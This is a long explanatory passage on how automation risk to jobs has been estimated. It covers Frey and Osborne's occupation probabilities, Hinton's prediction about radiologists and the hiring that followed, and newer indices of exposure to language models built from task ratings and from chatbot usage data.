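BLS analysts judge the effect of new technology one occupation at a time, and they have rarely projected that an occupation would collapse. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, scored 702 American occupations at once for how likely it was that computers and robots could do the work. They put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two".

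Official bodies soon used Frey and Osborne's scores, although the two had not been planning school places or advising students. In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, the BLS researcher Handel lists as examples the US president's economic report for 2016 and reports by the World Bank and the audit office of the US Congress. The International Labour Organization reported in 2015 that 56 per cent of jobs in five South-East Asian countries were at high risk.

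### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations as automatable or not, working with a group of machine-learning researchers and drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's O*NET description and asked whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do the work, given enough data. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought machines could do all its tasks, perhaps after some simplification. They chose occupations they felt sure about and labelled 37 of the 70 automatable.

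They then picked nine O*NET variables to represent what machines still did badly:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

O*NET rates most of these by the level an occupation needs. Screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, and open-heart surgery requires a high one.

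Next, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. For each occupation it calculates a number, *f*, from the nine ratings and converts it into a probability:

> probability of being automatable = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an *f* of 0.85 gives 0.7, and an *f* of 3 gives 0.95. Frey and Osborne's method, a Gaussian process, gives similar values of *f* to occupations with similar ratings. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, *f* tends towards zero and the probability towards one half.

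Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but there was no record of fully automated occupations to check whether the labels were right.

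Finally, they applied the classifier to all 702 occupations and grouped the jobs of 2010 by probability. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 accounted for 47 per cent of jobs, those between 0.3 and 0.7 for 19 per cent, and the rest for 33 per cent. The high-risk group included most transport, office and factory workers, and many in services, sales and construction. Occupations with higher pay and more graduates tended to have lower probabilities.

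### What the probability refers to

A probability of 0.9 means the classifier estimated a 90 per cent chance that an occupation is fully automatable. It does not mean that machines can do 90 per cent of the occupation's tasks or that 90 per cent of its workers will lose their jobs.

The 47 per cent also depends on Frey and Osborne's cut-off, which classed jobs as high-risk if their probability of automation was above 0.7. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the figure for other cut-offs. They counted only employees, which gives 48 per cent at 0.7.

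| Cut-off for high risk | Share of US employees above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also ignored cases where a machine takes over some tasks and the worker spends more time on others.

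Frey and Osborne also described high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. But a probability near 1 means only that the classifier was confident about the label. It does not indicate when employers would buy the machines.

Many readers mistook the figure for a forecast of job losses. New Statesman's *Is AI-led job displacement about to reshape the economy?* (2023) reported a claim that 47 per cent of jobs "would disappear". Sceptics made the same mistake. ITIF, a Washington think tank, published *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), and Handel, in a 2022 article for BLS, called the figure a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 per cent in 20 years.

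Converting this exposure score, like any other, into a number of jobs requires further assumptions about adoption and demand. To get a loss of 47 per cent, a forecaster would have to set the staffing pattern to zero for every high-risk occupation while holding output fixed, which Frey and Osborne did not do.

### Doubts about the labels

The labels were open to question. The Oxford group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although these jobs include interpreting a firm's records, interviewing its staff and giving advice. Coelli and Borland suspect that the group knew too little about what people do in some of the occupations it labelled.

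They also object to the condition "given enough data", because someone has to collect the data. Of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that the group labelled automatable, 12 have average or higher O*NET ratings for gathering information, so collecting data is part of the work in those occupations.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Handel quotes, complained in 2017 that the study implied a fall from a million grounds and maintenance workers to 50,000. He made the common mistake of reading a probability of 0.95 as a 95 per cent loss of jobs. His stronger objection was that he knew of no robots doing this work and no realistic demonstrations of any.

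Frey and Osborne expected dexterity to protect workers from automation, yet the average manual dexterity rating was 36 in their high-risk occupations and 22 in their low-risk ones. Managers and many professionals need little dexterity but a lot of persuasion and originality, so the social and creative ratings seem to have decided most of the ranking. Atalay found a correlation of 0.79 between the resulting score and an older measure that economists use, the share of an occupation's work that is routine.

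### Why another study found 9 per cent

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do different work. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures while another spends it talking to clients. The three economists therefore scored individual jobs, using an international survey that asks adults which tasks they do at work.

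Coelli and Borland describe how Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn first estimated how the Frey–Osborne probabilities varied with the tasks that American workers reported. They then used that relationship to calculate a probability of automation for each worker. By this method, only 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk.

The usual explanation for the gap is that many workers in high-risk occupations also do tasks that machines cannot. That can account for part of it, but variety within occupations should move jobs across the 0.7 threshold for high risk in both directions. Some workers in an occupation scored 0.6 must have more routine jobs than their colleagues, and those jobs would move into the high-risk group.

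Coelli and Borland think the main cause is the survey's lack of detail. It sorts American workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and covers a fixed set of tasks, so it cannot fully distinguish the occupations within a group. Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. Frey and Osborne would put half of its jobs at high risk. If workers in both occupations give similar answers to the survey, the model assigns everyone a probability near the average of 0.65, so none of the jobs counts as high risk, even though the work and the average risk are the same.

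The gap between 47 and 9 per cent therefore arises largely because the method behind the lower figure pulls the probabilities towards the middle, leaving fewer jobs above the cut-off. The lower figure also depends on the original 70 labels, since its model was estimated from the Frey–Osborne probabilities. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, though American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* describes such studies as suggesting that the number of jobs will fall by 9 to 47 per cent.

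### Occupations that writers said were threatened

The earlier figures for telemarketers, translators and other occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable come from Handel's article for BLS. Combined employment in the article's 27 occupations grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment.

He divided the occupations by whether earlier computing had affected them. The 17 it had affected, such as cashiers, programmers and journalists, grew by 2.7 per cent. The other 10, where robots and AI were the main threat, grew by 13.9 per cent. The number of warehouse and freight labourers rose by 27.5 per cent, probably because online shopping created work faster than robots removed it. The number of maids and housekeepers barely changed, though shops had sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002.

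Handel also found that 81 occupations lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. Data entry keyers, typists, switchboard operators and sewing machine operators were among the largest of these occupations, and Handel attributes most of the losses to older technology and foreign competition.

This is good evidence that mass displacement had not begun by 2018. It is a weaker test of Frey and Osborne's scores, because Handel's list contains the examples that writers happened to choose, and because Frey and Osborne's period of a decade or two from 2013 runs as late as 2033.

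### Ranking occupations and counting jobs

To test the scores, Atalay grouped American jobs into 100 broad occupations, calculated how much each one's share of employment grew between 2010 and 2019, and measured how much of the variation different predictors explained.

| Predictor | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|
| BLS projections for 2010–20 | 25.6% |
| Frey–Osborne score | 18.5% |
| Ease of moving the work abroad | 6.5% |
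| BLS projections and Frey–Osborne score together | 33.9% |

The single score did nearly three-quarters as well as the full BLS procedure, and adding it to the projections explained another 8.3 points. When two occupations had the same BLS projection but one scored 0 and the other 1, the share of employment in the one scored 1 typically grew by 16 percentage points less. BLS may have been too cautious about routine jobs, as it was about telemarketers and secretaries. But a forecaster in 2010 could not have made full use of this, because Atalay estimated the score's weight from the growth it was meant to predict.

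A score can do this well without indicating how many jobs will be lost. A hypothetical example with three occupations of equal size and two possible outcomes shows why.

| Score | Growth, outcome A | Growth, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +18% | +5% |
| 0.5 | +10% | −35% |
| 0.9 | +2% | −75% |
| All three | +10% | −35% |

The score explains all the variation in both outcomes, because the ranking is perfect and the steps are even. But employment rises by a tenth in A and falls by a third in B. To predict a number, a forecaster also needs to know how much growth changes with each step in the score, and how fast an occupation with a score of zero will grow. Frey and Osborne estimated neither, and could not have done so from workshop labels.

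Atalay's results supply both for the 2010s:

> growth in share of employment, 2010–19 = 10.5% − 22.7% × score

An occupation with a Frey and Osborne score of 1, meaning it was classified as certain to be automatable, typically lost about 12 per cent of its share of employment between 2010 and 2019. BLS counted about 143 million jobs in 2010 and 163 million in 2019, an increase of 14 per cent, so such an occupation would typically have had about as many workers in 2019 as in 2010.

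Even this modest effect is partly due to other causes. Routine jobs are common in factories, and American factories were losing share to services and foreign competitors anyway, so the estimated effect includes those losses too.

### Weaker results for detailed occupations

Coelli and Borland tested the scores on 701 detailed occupations between 2013 and 2018 and found that they explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in employment growth. Atalay also found that the scores predicted less well for finer categories. The shorter period probably lowered the figure too, since noise in survey counts can hide a slow trend over a few years.

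Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent in those five years, and in the others by 10.9 per cent. If the high-risk occupations started with 47 per cent of jobs, their share would have fallen to 46.2 per cent. At that pace they would lose about 3 percentage points in twenty years, within the 2 to 4 points that Handel expected for 2010 to 2030. Personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, grew from 1.14 million workers to more than 2 million.

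Coelli and Borland then compared the score with a simple division of occupations into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive. That division explained 8.2 per cent of the variation alone and 8.4 per cent with the score added. Atalay did not report a similar test, so any measure of routine work might have added some of the 8.3 points that the score added to the BLS projections.

ITIF compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with job growth from 2013 to 2021 and found a negative correlation of 0.26, so the scores explained about 7 per cent of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF lists as the occupation at highest risk, grew by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the lowest risk, fell by 8.9 per cent.

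The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* reports that, across countries, employment grew over a decade by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. But countries with more high-risk jobs in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards. The measure, which ranks occupations within a country, therefore did not predict which countries would lose jobs.

### The scores in the 2020s

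The newest test covers 2019 to 2024. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in occupations that Frey and Osborne had put at high risk and by 6 per cent in those at moderate risk. Low-risk occupations did better than both.

Small occupations can strongly affect the averages because every occupation counts equally. The high-risk group has only 36 occupations, and one of them, models, grew by 131 per cent. The other 35 fell by about 6 per cent on average, the same as the moderate group. The sample is also unusual because it consists of occupations at the two extremes of a separate score based on people's use of Microsoft's AI assistant.

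Some individual results fit the 2013 ranking well. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent, switchboard operators by 47 per cent, and proofreaders by 33 per cent. Other results do not fit, such as the 28 per cent rise in the number of forklift and industrial truck drivers, to whom the classifier gave a 0.93 probability of computerisation.

Advances in AI have also made the assumptions behind the ranking out of date. In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to replace people in creative or social work for at least a decade or two. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated a chatbot's jokes as at least as funny as those written by humans. In another study, several language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people. Robots have also become better at handling objects in cluttered places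 and at recovering when they drop something.

In a 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne noted that they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as being at low risk of automation. They expected generative AI to widen the range of work that machines could do. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*, they thought remote jobs were more likely to be automated than jobs that depend on meeting people. They also expected most firms to keep a person checking the output, because the systems still made things up.

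## The prediction that radiologists would not be needed

Geoffrey Hinton went further than Frey and Osborne, who ranked occupations but gave no advice on how many people to train for them. Hinton, a computer scientist, helped to develop deep learning, the method behind most current AI. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", meaning the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He then allowed more time, in a passage that The New Republic reprinted: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

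The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which was not. To decide whether to stop training them, a planner also needs to know how much of a radiologist's job is reading images, how many scans doctors will order and how many radiologists will retire. Hinton gave no figures for any of these, and he judged that there were "plenty of radiologists" without counting supply or demand.

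Hinton has since withdrawn part of the claim. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called it "a bad prediction". He had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. His remaining forecast cannot be proved wrong because it has no date or number of jobs.

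### Ten years of hiring

The software arrived, as Hinton expected. By the end of March 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medical devices, had authorised 1,164 AI products for radiology, according to RT Medical. These made up about three-quarters of all its AI authorisations. The FDA's list of AI products for all specialties had grown to 1,614 by September, IntuitionLabs reports.

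Demand for radiologists grew too. Diagnostic radiology had 1,099 training places in 2018, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, and the figures in AuntMinnie (2026) add up to 1,268 for 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that case loads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

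The number of radiologists rose by 10 to 17 per cent over roughly a decade, depending on the count. Since pay rose as well, demand probably grew faster than supply. Some of the scarcity, however, is part of a general shortage of doctors. In federal projections that the American College of Radiology (ACR) cites, supply in 2038 will meet 90 per cent of demand for radiologists and 88 per cent of demand for doctors in general.

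Hinton's remark may have put some students off radiology for a while. A doctor in training, writing in The New Republic, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. According to the APDR, places per 100 applicants rose from 55 in 2018 to 64 in 2020, and unfilled places rose from 10 to 35. By 2023 there were 50 places per 100 applicants, and programmes filled them all. The number of applicants fell again, by 14 per cent, between 2023 and 2026, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026). The radiologist Francis Deng attributes this partly to uncertainty about AI, but notes that interest in the specialty has always fluctuated.

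### Software in tests and in hospitals

In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Such results often fail to carry over to other hospitals. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on another hospital's scans. Among developers who disclosed their test sites in 2024, 38 per cent had tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurred and ambiguous images. Most products detect one condition in one kind of scan, and about 60 per cent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

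Good test results had misled buyers before. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms more accurately with detection software than without it. In 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying an extra $7 for each mammogram read with the software, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software had performed 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many of those shown prompts seem to have taken the absence of one as a sign that the film was clean. That software predates deep learning, so these results are a poor guide to the accuracy of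 current systems, but doctors may still defer to software in the same way.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that current AI tools save radiologists little time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that 75 per cent of British departments used AI, but only one in five reported that it had reduced their workload. Yee (2026), in *Week in Review*, describes a study in which AI flagged more lung nodules on CT scans but did not shorten reading times. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check whether each finding is real.

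Some hospital executives are more impressed. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in New York State, as saying that for low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan, AI is right 99.97 per cent of the time. That figure covers only scans with nothing to find, and software that called every scan normal would score 100 per cent on them. Before a hospital lets software clear scans alone, it needs to know how often the software calls a scan normal when it shows disease.

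### Liability and payment

The FDA asks makers of assistive software, which leaves the reading to a doctor, to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Makers of autonomous software must also prove that it will reject any scan it cannot handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may be used only on adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must stop if the picture is poor.

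Hospitals also have financial reasons to keep a doctor involved. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, as does Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. Many malpractice insurers do not cover diagnoses made by software alone. Radiologists who could be blamed for an error will keep checking every result, and doctors cited by MedicalBrief expect this to cancel much of the time the software saves.

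AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". If he is right, the profession has survived mostly because of rules. The British figures are evidence against this. Nearly three-quarters of the British departments that use AI to interpret images report no effect on their workload, even though Medicare's payment rule does not apply there. But British doctors are also responsible for their reports, so the comparison does not rule out liability as an explanation.

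### Other work, and more scans

In 2012 researchers followed staff radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software interpreted all the images and the other work per scan stayed the same, 56 per cent more scans would keep every radiologist busy.

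Growth on that scale has happened before. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent, while hospitals were replacing film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

But the 36 per cent figure comes from hospital staff, and some radiologists do little except read. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, read 150 to 200 studies per night shift. For someone who spends 90 per cent of the day reading, the same software would remove 90 per cent of the hours, and scans would have to increase tenfold to replace them.

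Hinton now explains his mistake by saying that cheaper reading leads to more scans. This explanation fits the change from film to digital better than the years since 2016. If most departments have saved no time with AI, it cannot have made reading much cheaper, and most of the recent growth in scans must have other causes. The Royal College cites an ageing population and clinical guidelines that call for additional scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that AI has made scans faster and cheaper to produce, which increases radiologists' work without helping them read the scans.

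### How the forecast could still come true

These findings describe AI as hospitals have used it so far, mostly to detect single conditions. The Royal College thinks AI could help most with tasks such as drafting reports, where departments use it least. Chang's company sells software that writes the conclusions of reports, and he estimates that it saves close to an hour per shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would let a radiologist handle about 11 per cent more scans. Complex imaging in Britain has grown by 5.9 per cent a year, so two years of growth would use up the gain. Further gains of that size, however, would soon overtake demand.

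The Royal College calculates that Britain has 32 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs and that the gap will reach 40 per cent by 2030 if nobody acts. Like older manpower requirements, this estimate is based on a standard of safe care, not on how many doctors hospitals would hire, and 38 per cent of departments froze recruitment in 2025. The College that sets the standard also represents radiologists. The table starts from the 32 per cent gap and assumes that complex imaging and the workforce keep growing at their average rates for the past five years, 5.9 and 3.9 per cent a year. It shows how the gap changes if each radiologist also handles more scans every year.

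| Yearly rise in scans per radiologist | Shortfall in 2030 | Shortfall in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 44% |
| 1.9% (the health service's target in England) | 32% | 32% |
| 4% | 25% | 17% |
| 6% | 17% | none |

The College's figure of 40 per cent is close to the first row, so it allows for almost no help from AI. If productivity rose by 6 per cent a year, the shortage would disappear at about the time doctors who start training now are settling into the job. Productivity rose much faster than that in a single year at Vancouver, but nobody has shown such a gain from AI across a health service.

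Gans thinks people should worry less about other jobs because radiologists have survived such an obvious threat. But the law and insurers protect radiologists by requiring a doctor's signature, and most workers have no such protection. The survival of radiologists is therefore weak evidence that call-centre staff, whom Hinton expects AI to replace, will keep their jobs.

### Stopping training or carrying on

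The New Republic's author was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and will probably finish training in about 2028. In radiology, residency alone (the hospital training after medical school) takes five or six years.

Suppose American programmes had taken Hinton's advice, admitted nobody from 2017, and started again in 2022, when his five years were up. Hospitals would have seen no shortfall until 2022, when the first missing class should have qualified. At 1,100 places a year, they would have lacked about 5,500 radiologists by the end of 2026, an eighth of the roughly 44,000 in the profession in 2023 on the ACR's figures. The next class would not qualify until 2027, and adding places in the meantime would not produce radiologists any sooner.

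If training programmes had ignored Hinton and AI had replaced radiologists when he predicted, about 5,500 doctors would have been training for work that was disappearing. Roughly 2.5 per cent of radiologists leave each year, so the profession would have needed about five years without recruits to shrink by that number. The error is the same size in both cases and takes about five years to correct.

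A surplus would mainly harm radiologists, who would lose income and perhaps have to retrain, though as qualified doctors they could take on the profession's other work. A shortage harms patients, who have to wait. Four-fifths of British clinical directors know of patients whose condition worsened because of delays caused by a lack of radiologists, and hospitals spent £362 million on stopgaps in 2025. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that nearly a million scan results in England took more than a month. Following Hinton's advice would have added to these delays, though it did not cause them. If a missing radiologist harms society three times as much as a surplus one, a planner should stop training radiologists only when more than 75 per cent sure that AI will take over on time.

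Stopping the training of radiologists would also leave fewer people able to supervise the software. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the software is wrong.

The choice is harder for a student than for a health service. A programme can cut its intake in any year, but a doctor who enters radiology in 2026 will qualify in about 2031 and may work into the 2060s. Acting on Hinton's prediction would have left hospitals short of staff, but his error in timing is small compared with a career of that length.

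## Task exposure scores for language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated each task in American occupations by whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could speed it up. Frey and Osborne had scored each occupation as a whole, and Hinton had judged radiologists by one of their tasks. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Economists now use the paper's scores more than any others to study AI and jobs.

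### What the raters judged

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 work activities that recur across occupations from O*NET. The researchers and contractors labelled the activities and some of the tasks, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled all the tasks. The contractors had experience judging the output of OpenAI's models but no experience of most of the jobs.

Each rater pictured a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model. The model could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing from the past year unless the worker supplied it. The rater then chose one of four labels:

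- **E0:** the model would not halve the time the task takes, or would lower the quality.
- **E1:** a chatbot alone would halve the time at equal quality.
- **E2:** a chatbot alone would not, but software that someone could build on top of the model would.
- **E3:** the model would halve the time if the worker also had a system that reads and makes images.

The researchers merged E3 into E2. In the worked examples they gave raters, repairing faulty equipment is E0 because it requires manual work. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2 because a doctor still has to make the final decision. Negotiating a contract is also E2 because, although each side could give its position to a model, many people would first have to accept the new tools. An E2 label therefore includes a guess about software and habits that did not yet exist.

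GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 81 per cent of tasks about whether a chatbot alone would be enough (the E1 label). Each gave that label to only about 15 per cent of tasks, so random labelling at the same rates would have produced about 75 per cent agreement. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels was 0.22, and counting E1 and E2 together raised it to 0.65.

### Scoring interpreters by hand

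An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with a weight *w* for those that need extra software:

> score = (E1 tasks + *w* × E2 tasks) ÷ all tasks

The researchers published scores with *w* at 0, ½ and 1, and preferred ½ to allow for the investment that new software requires. The human ratings for interpreters and translators are consistent with a list of 17 tasks, of which 13 are labelled E1, two E2 and two E0. The score is 13 ÷ 17, or 76.5 per cent, with *w* at 0, 14 ÷ 17 with *w* at ½, and 15 ÷ 17 with *w* at 1. The table compares this occupation with two others, using label counts worked out from the published percentages in the same way.

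| Occupation | E1, E2, E0 tasks | *w* = 0 | *w* = ½ | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 13, 2, 2 | 76.5% (1st) | 82.4% (3rd) | 88.2% (16th or lower) |
| Survey researchers | 12, 3, 1 | 75.0% (2nd) | 84.4% (1st) | 93.8% (16th or lower) |
| Writers and authors | 13, 7, 0 | 65.0% (6th or lower) | 82.5% (2nd) | 100% (joint 1st) |

Interpreters are the most exposed occupation in the country if only chatbots count, but at least 15 occupations rank above them if software that could be built on language models counts in full. Writers rank higher when that software counts. The scores use the same tasks and labels, so the rankings differ only because of the weight given to the software.

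If an interpreter's 17 tasks all take equally long, halving the time for the 13 E1 tasks saves 38 per cent of the hours, so a score of 82 per cent does not mean that AI could do 82 per cent of the job. The assumption of equal time is weak. When Eloundou and colleagues ignored how important each task was, barbers came out as fairly exposed, presumably because keeping records then counted as much as cutting hair.

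The weight also changes the headline results. With *w* at ½, 19 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. In the human ratings, the share was 3 per cent when only chatbots counted and 49 per cent when software counted in full.

### Other indices of exposure

Felten, Raj and Seamans rated abilities rather than tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they asked online survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Many occupations share an ability, so linking it to AI raises all their scores, whether or not AI can do the tasks they use it for. Eloundou and colleagues found little relation between an earlier version of this index and their own scores after accounting for other measures. Eisfeldt and three co-authors followed Eloundou's method much more closely. They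 used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to apply the same framework to O*NET tasks, with the same half weight for software.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) needed an index for countries that O*NET does not describe. Its 2025 version started from Polish labour data. According to a summary from Aix-Marseille Université, the researchers compared these data with a survey and several rounds of discussion among international experts, then used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25 per cent of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3 per cent are in the highest of the index's four exposure groups.

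These indices all rate what AI could do. Two others start from records of what people use it for.

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of observed exposure built by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They matched conversations with Claude, and requests that other companies' software sends to it, to O*NET tasks. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it E1 or E2. Uses in which Claude does the task by itself count as 1 and uses in which it only helps someone count as 0.5, so a task with three-fifths of its use automated would score about 0.8. If that task took a quarter of the working day, it would add 0.2 to the occupation's score.

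Observed exposure is far below potential exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, Eloundou's half-weighted score is 94 per cent and the observed score is 33 per cent. Computer programmers have the highest observed score, at 75 per cent, and 30 per cent of American workers are in occupations that score zero. The gap is partly due to slow adoption or legal limits. It also depends on which AI system people use, because Claude's records don't include, for example, a lawyer's use of a specialised legal product.

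Observed exposure also depends on the 2023 ratings. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that a task Eloundou and colleagues rated E0 cannot get a positive score, however much people use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only about 3 per cent of Claude use, but any mistaken E0 rating carries over into observed exposure.

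Microsoft's measure does not have this filter. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o classified each one using O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what Copilot did. For example, someone who asks how to mend a boiler is doing repair work, while the chatbot is giving instructions. In 40 per cent of conversations the two lists had no activity in common.

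For every activity that makes up at least 0.05 per cent of use, Tomlinson and colleagues multiplied three numbers and added up the products for each occupation:

> activity's contribution = share of conversations that completed the task × share in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity × the activity's importance to the occupation

An activity with values of 80, 50 and 30 per cent adds their product, 0.12, to the score. The final score is the average of the results for users' goals and Copilot's actions. Every activity above the threshold counts equally, so heavy consumer use of Copilot for a few activities cannot dominate the ranking. A different threshold would, however, change all the scores.

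Tomlinson's scores have a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou's, but Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rose with wages, while Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between exposure and wages. Both sets of scores differ much more from Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities. A newer British index of exposure to language models has a correlation of −0.58 with those probabilities, so the occupations most exposed to chatbots tend to be ones that Frey and Osborne thought safe.

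### Nine models, one set of instructions

Researchers now commonly have a language model do the rating. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues, who built the British index, tested how much the result depends on the model. They gave nine models, released by three companies between 2024 and 2026, the same 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations, or 1,100 cases in all. Each model estimated how likely AI was to cut the time an activity took by at least a quarter, half the cut that Eloundou required. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their own jobs.

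The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 per cent with one model and 38 per cent with another. The models ranked the jobs much more similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The next table shows how consistently two ratings that differed in one respect ordered the 1,100 cases, where 1 means the same order.

| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Only the random draw | 0.89 to 0.96 |
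| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Version of the model, Google | 0.75 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Replacing one Google model with another changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model did. Rerunning an index with the latest model may therefore produce changes that have nothing to do with work or with what AI can do.

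Averaging the nine models' scores raised the consistency from 0.75 to 0.96. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and all nine were probably trained on the same articles about which jobs AI threatens. If those articles are wrong, the models' scores will share the error. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect this.

The time threshold also affects the level of the scores much more than their order. When one model rated whether AI would save half the time instead of a quarter, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 per cent, but the two rankings of cases still had a correlation of 0.90. These results give some support to claims that one occupation is more exposed than another, but almost none to claims that a certain percentage of jobs is highly exposed, unless the researcher shows that the percentage holds when the rater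 and threshold change.

### Ratings based on evidence

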